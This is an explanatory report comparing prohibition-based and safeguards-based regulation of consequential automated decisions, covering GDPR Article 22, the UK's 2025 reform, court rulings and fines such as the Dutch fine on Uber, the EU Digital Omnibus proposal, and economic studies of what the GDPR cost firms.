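# Prohibition or safeguards: two ways to regulate consequential automated decisions

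## The two kinds of rule and how to compare them

Automated decision-making is the use of software to make decisions about people that clerks, underwriters or officials once made, such as who gets a loan, a job interview, a flat or a welfare payment. A consequential decision is one that has legal or similarly serious effects on the person. Legislatures have used two main kinds of rule to regulate how far software may make such decisions alone. A prohibition-based rule makes the activity unlawful unless an exception or an approval applies, while a safeguards-based rule makes it lawful as long as stated protections are in place. Regulators of medicines, chemicals and financial products have faced the same choice for much longer.

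A case from Berlin shows what each kind of rule requires of a lender. A customer of Deutsche Kreditbank applied for a credit card, and the bank's software rejected the application, although the customer had a good credit history and a high income. The customer asked for the reasons and complained to Berlin's data protection authority. The authority fined the bank €300,000 in May 2023, according to the GDPR Enforcement Tracker, a database of penalties under EU privacy law.

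That law is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), formally *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016). Its Article 22 bans the bank from letting software alone refuse the customer unless one of three exceptions applies: the decision is necessary for a contract with the customer, a statute authorises it, or the customer has explicitly consented. Even then, the bank must give the customer protections, including access to a human being and a chance to contest the result. In Britain, the bank would no longer need an exception. Since 5 February 2026, the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* has let software refuse the application as long as the bank tells the customer about the decision, hears their representations, provides human intervention on request and reconsiders the decision if they challenge it. Britain still bans decisions by software alone that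 use sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity, unless the person explicitly consents or a narrow public-interest condition applies.

The two laws might have had much the same result for the Berlin customer. The articles listed for the fine cover transparency, explanation and the safeguards that apply within the exceptions, but not the ban itself. The laws differ at an earlier step, on whether the bank has to justify using software at all.

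Both laws apply only to decisions that are solely automated, which the British statute defines as those with "no meaningful human involvement". An employee who clicks "confirm" on every score is not meaningfully involved. The person must understand the output, weigh other information and have authority to change the result.

### Silence, proof and timing

The clearest difference between the designs is what happens when nobody acts. American chemicals law illustrates this because Congress reversed the default in 2016. Before then, a company with a new chemical sent a notice to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). According to a summary by the law firm Williams Mullen, the law deemed that notice approved unless the agency concluded within 90 days that the chemical presented an unreasonable risk. A U.S. Senate report on the reform recorded the concern that the agency did not have to make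 any affirmative finding. Under the new law, EPA (2016) explained, the agency must issue a safety determination for each new chemical before it can go to market. The review period is still 90 days, but when the agency is too overworked to finish a review, the chemical is now held back instead of being approved by default.

The burden of proof tends to fall on whoever wants to depart from the default. The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) describes prior approval as a reversal of the burden: the state treats the product as dangerous "unless and until businesses do the scientific work" to show that it is safe. For most products in Europe, consumers and their associations must instead demonstrate the danger. EUR-Lex's *The precautionary principle*, an official summary of the same policy, lists medicines, pesticides and food additives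 as the exceptions. *Licensing high-risk artificial intelligence* (Malgieri and Pasquale, 2023) proposes adding high-risk AI to that list. It argues that developers often have far more resources than the authorities that supervise them, and that their systems are hard to inspect from outside, so a regulator who has to prove harm will usually act late or not at all.

Timing also matters, because most of the protections British law gives applicants apply after a refusal and help only people who suspect that something went wrong. Orwat, Bareis and colleagues (2022), in *Normative Challenges of Risk Regulation of Artificial Intelligence and Automated Decision-Making*, argue that many people never will. When software tailors each offer to each person, people cannot easily compare their treatment with anyone else's, and a discriminatory pattern is hard to notice and even harder to prove. They count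 this among the main justifications for prevention. Malgieri and Pasquale add that a late ban can itself do harm, as when Italy's data protection authority blocked the companion chatbot Replika and then ChatGPT in 2023, distressing users who had come to rely on them.

Orwat and colleagues also describe a difficulty with checking beforehand. Laws on equal treatment and data protection leave much to judges, who interpret them case by case, and such laws are hard to turn into general standards. A court has to decide whether one applicant was refused fairly, but an agency approving the scoring software has to decide in advance what fairness requires for every applicant the software will score.

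### The forms in between

Few rules are pure examples of either design. Biber and Ruhl (2016), in *The Permit Power Revisited*, place regulation on a line from exemption, where an activity needs no permission, to prohibition, where it is not allowed, with permits in between. An agency issues a specific permit to one applicant after studying the case, and the activity is unlawful until then. It issues a general permit for a whole class of activity, and anyone who meets the terms may go ahead until the agency withdraws it. The forms of regulation that matter for automated decisions fit on the same line.

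| Form | If nobody acts | What the operator must do first | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban with exceptions | Unlawful | Judge for itself that an exception fits | The GDPR on solely automated decisions |
| Approval before use | Unlawful | Persuade a regulator with evidence | Medicines |
| Permission with conditions | Lawful | Put the stated protections in place | British law since February 2026 |
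| Liability alone | Lawful | Nothing, but pay for harm that someone later proves | Ordinary claims for damages |

Some rules fall between these two kinds. Under a notice-of-intent system, the operator tells the agency what it plans to do and proceeds unless the agency moves to stop it, which is close to how American chemicals law worked before 2016. An agency could also approve the software that makes the decisions instead of each decision, since it could not examine every loan. Medicines regulators do something similar when they approve a drug and leave the prescriptions to doctors.

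Biber and Ruhl suggest starting with general permits for activities that are low-risk and similar from case to case, specific permits for activities that are both risky and varied, and something intermediate for mixed cases. They then adjust for side effects. Applying for a permit has a large fixed cost, which weighs most on small firms and favours incumbents who have already been through the process. But the agency also learns from applications who is doing what, and where. It does not get this information under a general permit with no duty to notify. The British provisions on automated decisions are this kind of permit, so a lender need not tell the regulator that its software has begun refusing people.

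The labels can mislead about how much automation a rule allows. Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), described the British reform as a move from "a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards" (quoted in Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance*). Erskine-Fox (2026), in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, shortens this to "ban-with-exceptions" and "allow-with-safeguards". Both descriptions are accurate about the default. But under the GDPR no authority checks beforehand whether an exception applies, so Malgieri and Pasquale class the GDPR as mostly after-the-fact regulation, despite its ban. Legislatures can also create exceptions for particular cases. Germany passed a statute specifically to let Schufa, the country's main credit bureau, process personal data for its scores,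 as Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* reports. British businesses lobbied for years for freedom to automate decisions, often "without appreciating it was not illegal" under the old law, according to Chambers' *What did the UK mean by smart data use*.

A lender under a prohibition can automate more decisions than one under a permissive rule with safeguards. For example, if explicit consent lifts the ban, a lender could add a consent box to its application form and automate every decision for the applicants who tick it. Another lender might work under a permissive rule whose safeguards include a trained reviewer who reassesses each refused application from scratch, and it might find that automation is no longer profitable.

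A lender can also avoid both kinds of rule by keeping a person in the process. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft impact assessment, reports that only 1% of British businesses handling digitised personal data said they used automated decision-making in 2024, compared with 10% of large firms. The ICO explains that many firms class their systems as "decision support" because some human involvement remains, so it does not conclude that automation is rare. How much involvement counts as meaningful may therefore matter more than which default the legislature chose.

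### Two ways for a regulator to be wrong

A regulator can err by allowing something harmful (a wrongful permission) or by blocking something good (a wrongful refusal). These are the regulator's errors, distinct from a lender's error in turning down a sound borrower. The default determines which error an inactive regulator makes. The European Commission therefore asks authorities to weigh the consequences of acting against those of not acting, and to revisit precautionary measures as the science develops. It accepts that a total ban is sometimes disproportionate to a potential risk and sometimes the only possible response.

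Wrongly approving a system leaves more evidence than wrongly keeping one out. Suppose an agency approves scoring software that turns out to mark down applicants from certain districts. Some of them complain, a journalist or a court reconstructs what happened, and an official has to answer for it. Now suppose the agency keeps out software that would have allowed safe lending to people with short credit histories. Human underwriters keep turning those people away, and the rejected applicants don't know that a better system was awaiting approval. Nobody complains, and there is no product to inspect. An official who fears blame therefore has a reason to refuse or delay approval, even where permission would do more good.

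This asymmetry is probably weaker for automated decisions than for medicines, because victims of a biased score may not know they are victims. Malgieri and Pasquale argue that governments instead lean towards permission, because jobs and growth are far easier to quantify than the effects of discrimination or disinformation. The two arguments are compatible, because a particular borrower who never got a loan goes unnoticed, while ministers see forecasts of what an industry will add to the economy.

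### What to measure, and against what

Rules in fields as different as drugs and lending can be compared by their compliance cost, enforcement outcomes and effect on innovation, though each of these measures misses something.

Compliance cost is what the regulated party spends to obey. For automated decisions, the ICO lists the costs of reading its new guidance (put at £111 per organisation), revising policies and contracts, vetting suppliers, testing for fairness, keeping records and answering requests. The measure excludes what a firm loses by not acting, so a total ban that everyone obeys costs almost nothing to comply with and, on this measure alone, would look cheaper than the lightest safeguards. It also excludes harm to other people, such as the delay and stress for people the software wrongly flags.

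Enforcement outcomes are the fines, orders, complaints and successful challenges that a rule produces. Datenschutz notizen's *Automated credit scoring under scrutiny in Europe* reports that in September 2025 Hamburg's data protection authority fined a financial company €492,000 over automated credit card refusals, after the company gave customers boilerplate answers. Like the Berlin fine, this is evidence that the authorities will punish a poor explanation, but it is weak evidence about refusals that nobody questioned. Fines may be rare because firms obey or because the regulator cannot see what they do. A fine also need not change behaviour if, as Malgieri and Pasquale warn, the firm treats it as a cost of doing business. An approval system blocks some bad products before they reach the market, so it produces rejected applications where a safeguards-based rule would produce penalties.

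Researchers measure innovation by counting such things as new products, new firms, investment or adoption. These counts don't separate useful products from harmful ones, so a rule that keeps out only harmful products will still appear to reduce innovation. Surveys are weaker evidence still. In one cited by the ICO, 34% of larger British firms named regulatory compliance among their top barriers to adopting AI, but managers' answers don't show what their firms would have done under a different rule.

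Much of the evidence for or against a rule is a forecast made before the rule took effect. The British government predicted that its reform would save businesses about £4.7 million a year, assuming they would need 20% less legal advice. The ICO's assessment repeats the figure. In a footnote it attributes the saving to the legislation and not to the guidance, but its summary of impacts lists the saving as a benefit of the guidance. The ICO does acknowledge the risk of optimism bias, the tendency of planners to overestimate success. The assessment compares the new law with and without new guidance, so it could not show whether the safeguards cost firms less than the old ban did.

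A natural experiment gives stronger evidence because it measures what people did. It is a change in rules that affects some firms or products and not comparable others. The usual calculation takes the change in the affected group and subtracts the change in the unaffected group over the same period:

effect = (affected after − affected before) − (unaffected after − unaffected before)

If automated approvals rose from 40% to 60% of loans at lenders under a new rule, and from 40% to 50% at similar lenders outside it, the rule's estimated effect is an increase of 10 percentage points. Subtracting the second rise from the first removes the effect of trends that affected both groups, such as cheaper software or a boom in borrowing, which a forecaster would have to guess at.

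The method works only if the two groups would likely have moved in parallel without the rule change. It fails if firms shift business between the groups to escape the rule, or if something else affects one group at the same time. Britain's reform has a clear start date, since Erskine-Fox notes that the provisions are not retroactive, but it has no obvious comparison group. Lenders on the Continent face different borrowers and interest rates. British decisions that use sensitive data stayed under a ban and might serve instead, but they differ from ordinary lending in many ways besides the rule.

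## The EU prohibition on solely automated decisions

Article 22 of the GDPR has applied since May 2018. It covers a decision about a person only if software alone produces the decision and the decision has legal effects on the person or affects them in a similarly significant way. The law's preamble gives two examples, the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruiting without human intervention. A personalised advert would usually fall outside the article, because seeing one advert instead of another rarely changes much for the viewer.

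A decision that meets all three conditions is unlawful unless an exception applies. Businesses have most reason to want the contract exception, which requires the automated decision to be "necessary" for a contract with the person. Under guidance that Europe's data protection authorities endorsed in 2018, a firm cannot rely on this exception if a less intrusive method would achieve the same end. A bank that could reasonably have an employee look at each application would therefore struggle to use it, but an employer with tens of thousands of applicants might need software to draw up a shortlist. The exception for explicit consent applies only if the person gives consent freely, which a bank would find hard to show if it refused to lend to anyone who did not consent.

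Operators who rely on contract or consent must still offer the person human intervention, a hearing and a chance to contest the result. When a statute authorises the decision, the statute itself must contain suitable protections.

The contract exception is not enough when a decision uses sensitive data, such as data about health, ethnicity or sexual orientation. The operator needs either explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest, plus protective measures in both cases. This restriction may also cover data that reveals sensitive facts only indirectly. In a 2022 case about Lithuanian anti-corruption declarations, the EU's Court of Justice held that a partner's name can count as sensitive data because it may reveal a person's sexual orientation. The same reasoning could apply to a scoring model that infers illness from shopping habits.

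### A ban or a right to object

Article 22 gives people "the right not to be subject to" a solely automated decision. For years lawyers disagreed about whether this bans such decisions or only lets a person object to them. Under a ban, a bank needs an exception before it automates any of these decisions. If people had to invoke the right, the bank could automate them all and have an employee step in only for the few people who complained. Article 22 would then be a rather weak safeguards-based rule.

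Supporters of the second reading pointed out that the article sits in the GDPR's chapter on individual rights, under a heading that begins "Right to object". They also noted that the EU's directive on police data, which legislators adopted on the same day, explicitly requires member states to prohibit such decisions, and argued that legislators would have used similar wording in the GDPR if they had wanted a ban. The case for a ban rests on the exceptions, and it seems stronger, because the exceptions would have almost no effect under the second reading. If automation were lawful until a customer objected, no firm would ever need explicit consent. And a person whose case falls within the contract exception can demand human intervention anyway, which is roughly what an objector would get outside it.

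In SCHUFA (C-634/21), decided in December 2023, the Court of Justice settled that Article 22 is a "prohibition in principle" that applies whether or not anyone invokes it. The case was mainly about whether producing a credit score counts as an automated decision. A German woman had failed to get a loan after the lender received a poor score from Schufa, the credit bureau. She asked Schufa how it had calculated the score. Schufa described its method in general terms, withheld the details as trade secrets, and argued that the lender made the decision, not the bureau. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. It reasoned that otherwise nobody would have to explain the refusal, because the lender often does not know how the score was calculated, and the bureau, which does, would have no duty to tell the applicant.

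The ruling also makes it harder to avoid the ban by having an employee sign off on the decision. If loan officers reject almost everyone with a low score, as the German court had found, their sign-off does not take the score outside Article 22. The Court did not say how heavily a lender can rely on a score before Article 22 applies, so a lender that combines the score with its own assessment of income and savings cannot be sure whether the score is covered.

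In February 2025, a second judgment, Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22), addressed what a person may find out about an automated decision. A mobile phone operator had refused an Austrian customer a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit check. The Court held that the company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to her data, in a form she can understand. Handing over the algorithm is not enough, because few people could understand it. The Court suggested that a company might instead tell the customer how far different data about her would have changed the result, for instance that two more years at the same address would have led to approval. If the company invokes trade secrets, it must show the disputed information to the regulator or court, which then decides how much the customer may see. Member states cannot make a blanket rule that exempts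 trade secrets from disclosure.

### Enforcement before Uber

Europe had a similar rule for more than twenty years before the GDPR. Article 15 of the 1995 Data Protection Directive, which drew on a French law of 1978, gave people a right not to be subject to certain automated decisions. Few people invoked it, and courts read it narrowly. In 2014 Germany's highest civil court held that a credit score was not an automated decision as long as a human made the final decision. The Court of Justice rejected a similar position nine years later.

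The first notable fines under the GDPR came in 2021, when the Italian authority fined two food delivery companies, Foodinho (a subsidiary of Glovo) €2.6 million and Deliveroo €2.5 million. Both companies used software to score riders and give the best-scoring ones first choice of shifts, and neither gave riders a proper way to reach a human or contest the outcome. The authority fined Foodinho a further €5 million in November 2024, after an investigation that began with the death of a young rider in Florence. After he died, the company's system had sent him an automated message saying it had deactivated his account.

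British and Portuguese drivers whom Uber had dismissed for suspected fraud sued in Amsterdam, as did drivers for its rival Ola. Uber replied that its staff reviewed each case. The district court accepted this in 2021, but in April 2023 the appeal court found that the staff's role in the dismissals was little more than symbolic. It ordered both companies to give drivers more information about how their systems made decisions. It also treated several routine functions as automated decisions, including the scoring of drivers for fraud risk. Under these rulings, a company that denies its decisions are "solely automated" has to show what its reviewers did, not just that it employs some.

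| Date | Authority | Company | Fine | Main fault concerning automated decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Italy | Foodinho | €2.6 million | Missing safeguards |
| 2021 | Italy | Deliveroo | €2.5 million | Missing safeguards |
| May 2023 | Berlin | Deutsche Kreditbank | €300,000 | Poor explanation |
| November 2024 | Italy | Foodinho | €5 million | Missing safeguards |
| September 2025 | Hamburg | A financial company | €492,000 | Poor explanation |
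| August 2026 | Netherlands | Uber | €824,990,000 | No human involved, poor information |

The first five fines total about €11 million. Even this figure overstates the penalty for automated decisions, because the Italian fines were also for other breaches, such as weak security. The Hamburg authority reduced its fine because the company cooperated. In all five cases the authorities mainly objected to missing protections or poor explanations. A safeguards-based rule would also have made this conduct unlawful, so until 2026 the fines offer little evidence of what a ban adds.

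### The Uber fine

The Dutch case is different because the authority punished Uber for having no human involved before the decision. The incidents took place between 2018 and 2022, according to *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, a summary from the EDPB, the board in which Europe's data protection regulators coordinate. Uber's software temporarily blocked drivers' accounts when it suspected fraud or when customer ratings fell too low, and permanently blocked them when ratings stayed low. Sterling reported for Reuters, in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, that the signs of fraud included needless detours and accepting trips without intending to complete them. *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice from CNIL, the French regulator that worked on the case, describes a "complete absence of human intervention".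 The Dutch authority also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about how the system worked.

"These decisions should have been looked at first by a human being," the authority's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, said in a statement quoted in *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (Rijo, 2026). The word "first" matters because a rule like Britain's lets a platform block a driver and then provide human review if the driver asks for it. A wrongly accused driver would still lose several days' income while waiting for the review. Under such a rule, Uber might have been liable only for providing poor information and for any failure to offer review afterwards.

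The case began when 171 French drivers went to the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights group, which complained to CNIL in 2020 and added to the complaint in 2021. CNIL passed the file to the Netherlands because Uber has its European headquarters in Amsterdam. According to CNIL, the same complaint had already led to two Dutch fines for other breaches: €10 million in December 2023 for failing to inform drivers, and €290 million in July 2024 for sending their data outside the EU.

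The GDPR lets regulators fine a large company up to 4% of its worldwide annual turnover for breaching Article 22. Uber's turnover in 2025 was about €44.5 billion, so the maximum is roughly €1.78 billion. Rijo calculates that the fine is about 46% of the maximum and 1.85% of turnover, which is less than a week's sales. The authority has not said how much of the fine is for the automated decisions and how much is for the poor information.

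Uber calls the fine disproportionate and says that few drivers suffered, counting 126 in Europe who lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021. That count leaves out four of the five years and everyone the software suspended for suspected fraud, so dividing the fine by 126, which gives about €6.5 million per driver, is misleading. The Next Web's *Uber is fined 825 million euros over automated driver suspensions* reported in August that the authority had not published a total number of affected drivers. In any case, the GDPR ties the maximum fine to the size of the company, not the number of victims, and the drivers receive none of the money. According to Sterling, PersonalData.io, a Swiss group that helped the drivers obtain their data, is preparing a class action for compensation.

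The two sides also disagree about the facts. Uber told Reuters that it had never automated a permanent deactivation and that the fraud suspensions were usually brief. But Gore-Langton (2026), in *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers’ rights*, reports the company as saying that it "no longer" deactivates accounts permanently through automated systems alone. This suggests that it once did, though the wording may be a journalist's loose paraphrase. Uber has appealed, so the courts will have to resolve the disagreement. Newman (2026), in *Uber fined €825m by Dutch privacy watchdog over driver deactivations*, expects the appeals to take up to several years.

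### Does a fine this late deter anyone?

The fine came six years after the French complaint and eight years after the first incidents. A company deciding in 2018 whether to pay for human reviewers would have compared their cost with the size, likelihood and delay of a possible fine.

Suppose, for illustration, that reviewers would have cost a platform €20 million a year for five years, or €100 million in total, and that the platform could earn 8% a year on money it had not yet paid out. An €825 million fine due six years after the middle of that period would be worth about €520 million at the time of the conduct. The platform would expect to save money by breaking the rule unless it put the chance of the fine at about one in five or higher. If it expected the courts to halve the fine on appeal, the threshold would rise to nearly two in five. In 2018 no regulator had imposed a comparable fine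 under Article 22, so the platform's lawyers could reasonably have put the chance well below either figure.

The way the law sets fines partly makes up for the delay. The Dutch authority based Uber's fine on its turnover in 2025, when the company was far larger than in 2018, so the delay increased the fine. This works only against companies that grow, and a failing start-up could end up paying almost nothing.

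According to the EDPB's summary, Uber has stopped the violations. The fine probably did not cause this, because the incidents in the case end in 2022, four years before the authority imposed it. The complaint, the investigation and the Amsterdam lawsuits are more likely causes, though Uber may also have had commercial reasons to change its system. Since August 2026, other large platforms have had an example of a fine that exceeds any plausible saving on reviewers. I expect this to have some deterrent effect, but nobody has measured it yet.

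 Smaller firms, and firms whose decisions nobody notices, have less to fear.

The main weakness in enforcement is detecting violations. Drivers know at once that they have lost their accounts and can share their experiences, and in this case a human rights group and a data rights group helped them build a complaint. A refused borrower usually has none of these advantages. Even a huge fine adds little deterrence if violations are almost never discovered. The fine also gives companies a reason to involve an employee in the decisions, which helps drivers only if the employee actually corrects the software's mistakes.

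### The proposal to rewrite Article 22

While the Dutch authority was finishing the Uber case, the EU began to reconsider the rule. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), published on 19 November 2025 and known as the Digital Omnibus, would amend several digital laws and change Article 22.

The first concerns the disputed wording of a right not to be subject to a decision, which the Commission's text replaces with a rule that a consequential decision may rest solely on automated processing "only where" one of the three exceptions applies. Allowing such decisions only if an exception applies has the same legal effect as forbidding them unless one does, though it sounds more permissive. The default would remain a prohibition, as established in SCHUFA, but the law would no longer express it as an individual right.

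The second change goes further by letting a decision count as necessary for a contract "regardless of whether the decision could be taken otherwise than by solely automated means". This would remove the main obstacle to using the contract exception, which is that a human could take almost any decision that software takes. A bank could then automate its lending decisions much more easily, as long as it offered human intervention and a way to contest the result. Under this rule, Uber could have argued that blocking suspected fraudsters was necessary to perform its contracts with drivers, and the dispute would have been about its safeguards instead. The EU rule would formally remain a prohibition, but for decisions about contracts it would work much like a safeguards-based rule. The stricter treatment of sensitive data would stay.

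The Commission says that the package is not meant to weaken protections. But *The Digital Omnibus*, by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, describes Article 22 as one of the GDPR's key safeguards and the proposal as an attempt to weaken it. *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (Barczentewicz, 2026), by contrast, calls the wording on contracts the Commission's most useful clarification of the article. Barczentewicz, a critic of Europe's privacy regulators, argues that they will read any exception narrowly unless the binding text stops them.

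In February 2026, the first draft from the Council of the EU, where the member states' governments negotiate, dropped the Commission's changes to the structure of Article 22. EDRi welcomed their removal in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The business federation Svenskt Näringsliv, in *Rådet backar från förenkling av GDPR-regler*, saw the Council's wider retreat from the Commission's GDPR changes as a step in entirely the wrong direction.

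A later draft, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) of 22 June, restores "the right not to be subject to" a decision and keeps the three exceptions, the safeguards and the limits on sensitive data. It removes the Commission's wording on contracts from the article but keeps the idea in a recital, one of the explanatory passages at the front of an EU law. The recital states that a company may automate a decision even if a human could also have taken it. Courts use recitals to interpret a law, but a recital cannot override the law's binding provisions, so a bank that relied on this one would have a decent argument but could still lose in court.

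Barczentewicz also objects that the Council would have the EDPB specify the criteria for decisions based on profiling, but the GDPR already gives the board this task, and the June draft mostly updates the reference to the renumbered paragraph. His stronger, broader complaint is that if the binding text leaves "necessary" undefined, the regulators' guidance will continue to shape its meaning until a court rules otherwise.

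The governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, as the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced. White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, quotes the Irish minister Thomas Byrne, who promised that the measures would cut compliance costs. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, writes that the package makes data easier to use, often at the expense of privacy. Both articles concentrate on other parts of the package, such as AI training and cookie banners.

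The European Parliament had not settled its position by then, and negotiations between the institutions cannot start until it does. Two committees share the work. Aura Salla, of the centre-right European People's Party, leads for the industry committee. Marina Kaljurand, of the Socialists and Democrats, leads for the civil liberties committee and has been openly sceptical of the package. In March the EU's heads of government asked for agreement on all such packages before the end of 2026, a deadline that Parliament's delay makes hard to meet. Until the institutions agree on a text, the 2016 wording of Article 22 stays in force, along with the Court's reading of it as a ban.

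## What the GDPR cost firms and did to innovation

The case for loosening the GDPR rests partly on estimates of what it has cost business. In *Privacy regulation and firm performance*, the economists Carl Benedikt Frey and Giorgio Presidente (2024) found no significant average effect on profits or sales across all the firms they studied. Technology firms lost 2.1% of their profits, and their sales did not change. An early version of the work gave much larger average losses for exposed companies, at 8% of profits and 2% of sales, according to The Living Library's summary, *The GDPR effect*. Amazon gives the same figures in promoting a report that recommends simpler compliance.

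### Profits and the cost of data

The GDPR applies to any company that serves people in the EU, wherever the company is based, so Frey and Presidente compared firms by their exposure to the EU market. For each industry in each country, they calculated the share of consumer sales made in the EU in 2010, then tested whether more exposed firms did worse once the GDPR applied. Their main sample covers 276,638 firms with patents in 31 countries. It excludes European firms so that swings in Europe's economy would not distort the result. The 2.1% loss is associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in exposure.

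One-off expenses and wage bills rose at the exposed technology firms, but ordinary operating costs did not, which suggests that the firms were mainly paying to set up compliance. The loss appears in 2017, a year before the GDPR applied, and is no longer statistically significant from 2019. Frey and Presidente think firms prepared early and the costs then faded. That is plausible, but only about 5% of their observations are from 2019, so a continuing loss would have been hard to detect. They also decline to call the link causal, because exposure to Europe may be correlated with something they could not observe.

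*Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2024, revised February 2026) uses records from one of the largest cloud-computing providers to compare about 16,000 firms that used data centres only in Europe with a similar number that used them only in the United States. The two groups had followed the same trend before May 2018. In the second year after that, the European firms stored 26% less data and used 15% less computing than the comparison implied they otherwise would have. They may not have deleted any data, because their storage could have grown more slowly instead.

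To turn this into a cost, Demirer and colleagues looked at how firms combine data and computing:

computing ÷ data is proportional to ((1 + λ) × price of data ÷ price of computing)^σ

Here λ is the extra cost that the GDPR adds to each unit of data, and σ measures how easily a firm can replace data with computing. Estimates of σ from earlier price changes range from 0.32 to 0.44, which means that firms cannot easily replace one with the other. If σ is 0.4 and a firm's ratio of computing to data rises by 8% while cloud prices stay the same, the firm is behaving as if data had become a little over 20% more expensive. The average estimate of this increase was 22.4%, which assumes that, without the GDPR, European firms' technology would have developed along the same lines as American firms' technology.

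This large increase had a small effect on total costs, because data is a small part of most firms' spending. Variable production costs rose by about 0.6% for software firms, 0.2% for service firms and less than 0.1% for manufacturers. Across all EU firms in those industries, that comes to €18.1 billion a year. The figure leaves out fixed costs, such as redesigning systems, and any products that firms never developed.

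### New apps, new firms and new products

The most dramatic estimates of lost innovation come from *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, in which Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) tracked 4.1 million Android apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. They concluded that the GDPR drove out about a third of the available apps and cut the arrival of new ones by 47%. The apps that left had few users, so the loss of new ones matters more. Janßen and colleagues estimated that consumers would eventually lose about a third of the benefit they got from apps. In their baseline calculation, they assumed that nobody can predict which apps will succeed, so halving the number of new apps also halves the number of hits. But the number of new apps that reached 100,000 installations fell by 40%, slightly less than the 47% fall in all new apps, so the true loss may be somewhat smaller.

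The bigger problem is that the study has no control group. In the year after the GDPR took effect, 42% of apps from EU developers disappeared, compared with 38% to 50% of apps from six countries outside the EU, including Japan and India. Janßen and colleagues take this as a sign that the GDPR affected developers everywhere. But the figures would look much the same if the GDPR had not caused the exits.

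Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) offered another explanation in a response to the paper. Google had announced in December 2017 that it would start removing outdated apps, and it was also purging apps that collected sensitive data without a privacy policy. The number of apps began to fall about two months before the GDPR applied, with 116,654 disappearing in a single day. Apple's store, which had always removed old apps, had no such collapse. Janßen and colleagues point out that apps requesting sensitive permissions were almost twice as likely to leave as other apps. However, Google's purge targeted some of the same apps, so this doesn't show whether the GDPR or the purge made them leave.

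The evidence on new apps is better. The number of new apps also fell by about half on Apple's store, which Google's clean-up cannot explain. The fall began before the GDPR took effect, either because developers saw the law coming or because the app market was maturing anyway. Of the 650 German developers Janßen and colleagues surveyed, one in eleven said they had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. The GDPR probably discouraged some new apps, but the study does not show how many.

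Studies of venture capital can use the United States as a comparison group. Jia, Jin and Wagman found that the monthly number of deals in EU technology ventures fell by 26% relative to American ones after the GDPR took effect. Deals involving foreign investors fell by 22% and those involving domestic investors by 12%, perhaps because foreigners found it harder to judge how strictly each country would enforce the law. The journal's publisher, INFORMS, reported in a release, *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (2021), that the fall was larger, at about 30% each, for ventures up to three years old and for those that relied heavily on data. Jin, Leccese and colleagues (2025) found in *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* that American investors became less likely to lead funding rounds in the EU or to invest there alone.

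The 26% probably overstates what Europe lost, because investors can move money from Europe to America. If each had 100 deals a month and the GDPR caused investors to move ten of them from Europe to America, Europe would lose 10% of its deals. But it would then have 90 to America's 110, a relative fall of 18%. A boom in American venture capital would also widen the gap, but Jia and colleagues found a similar fall relative to the rest of the world, which makes a purely American cause less likely. Their data end in April 2019, and the effect was largest in the first six months, so some investors may only have been waiting to see how regulators would behave.

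Established companies seem to have changed the kind of innovation they did, but not the amount. In *The impact of the EU General data protection regulation on product innovation*, Blind, Niebel and Rammer (2023) followed 6,190 German firms from 2011 to 2020. They compared firms whose managers said data protection rules had affected their innovation with similar firms whose managers said they had not. Total sales from new products did not change significantly. But in the affected firms, the share of sales from products new to the market fell by 0.9 percentage points, from only about 2%, while the share from products new only to the firm rose by 1.8 points. Blind and colleagues think that compliance forced firms to reorganise their data, which helped them improve existing products but left fewer resources for original ones. Because managers themselves reported whether their firms were affected,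 some may have blamed the law for projects that were failing anyway.

### Who paid and who benefited

Small firms generally bore more of the cost. Demirer and colleagues estimate that the GDPR raised the cost of data by 29% for the smallest fifth of firms and by 14% for the largest fifth. The real gap is probably wider, because their estimate omits fixed costs such as a data protection officer, which take up a far larger share of a small firm's revenue. Frey and Presidente also found larger losses among small firms when they measured size by employees or assets, but not by sales. In the German study, small and young firms drove the shift away from original products. The GDPR exempts firms with fewer than 250 employees from keeping records of how they process data, but only if the processing is occasional and low-risk, which rules out most firms that keep a customer database.

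Researchers have measured the benefits much less well. Johnson (2023) reviewed the field in *Economic research on privacy regulation* and found that most studies document harm to firms, alongside some objective improvements in privacy. In the app study, for example, about 50% of new apps asked for at least one sensitive permission before the GDPR and about 44% did afterwards, although part of that fall continued an earlier trend.

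None of the cost estimates subtracts such gains. The estimate of what consumers lost from missing apps values an app by how much people use it, so an app that quietly sold its users' locations counts as a loss to them when it disappears. For automated decisions, the main benefit would be having a person catch mistakes, such as a wrongly refused loan or a wrongly suspended driver. These studies do not count caught mistakes, so they cannot show whether the GDPR was worth its cost.

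### Why the estimates do not measure the ban

The GDPR is mostly a set of safeguards, with the Article 22 ban as one small part, and all of it began to apply on the same day in May 2018. From then on, a bank had to keep records of its data processing, secure its data, answer customers' requests and report breaches within 72 hours, as well as check whether its automated decisions were lawful. If its costs then rose by 5% more than those of an American bank, the ban might have caused most of the increase or none of it. Separating the ban's effect from that of the safeguards would require a group of firms that faced only the safeguards, and none of these studies has one. Demirer and colleagues list the duties that made data more expensive, including customers' rights under Articles 14 to 21, but they do not list Article 22.

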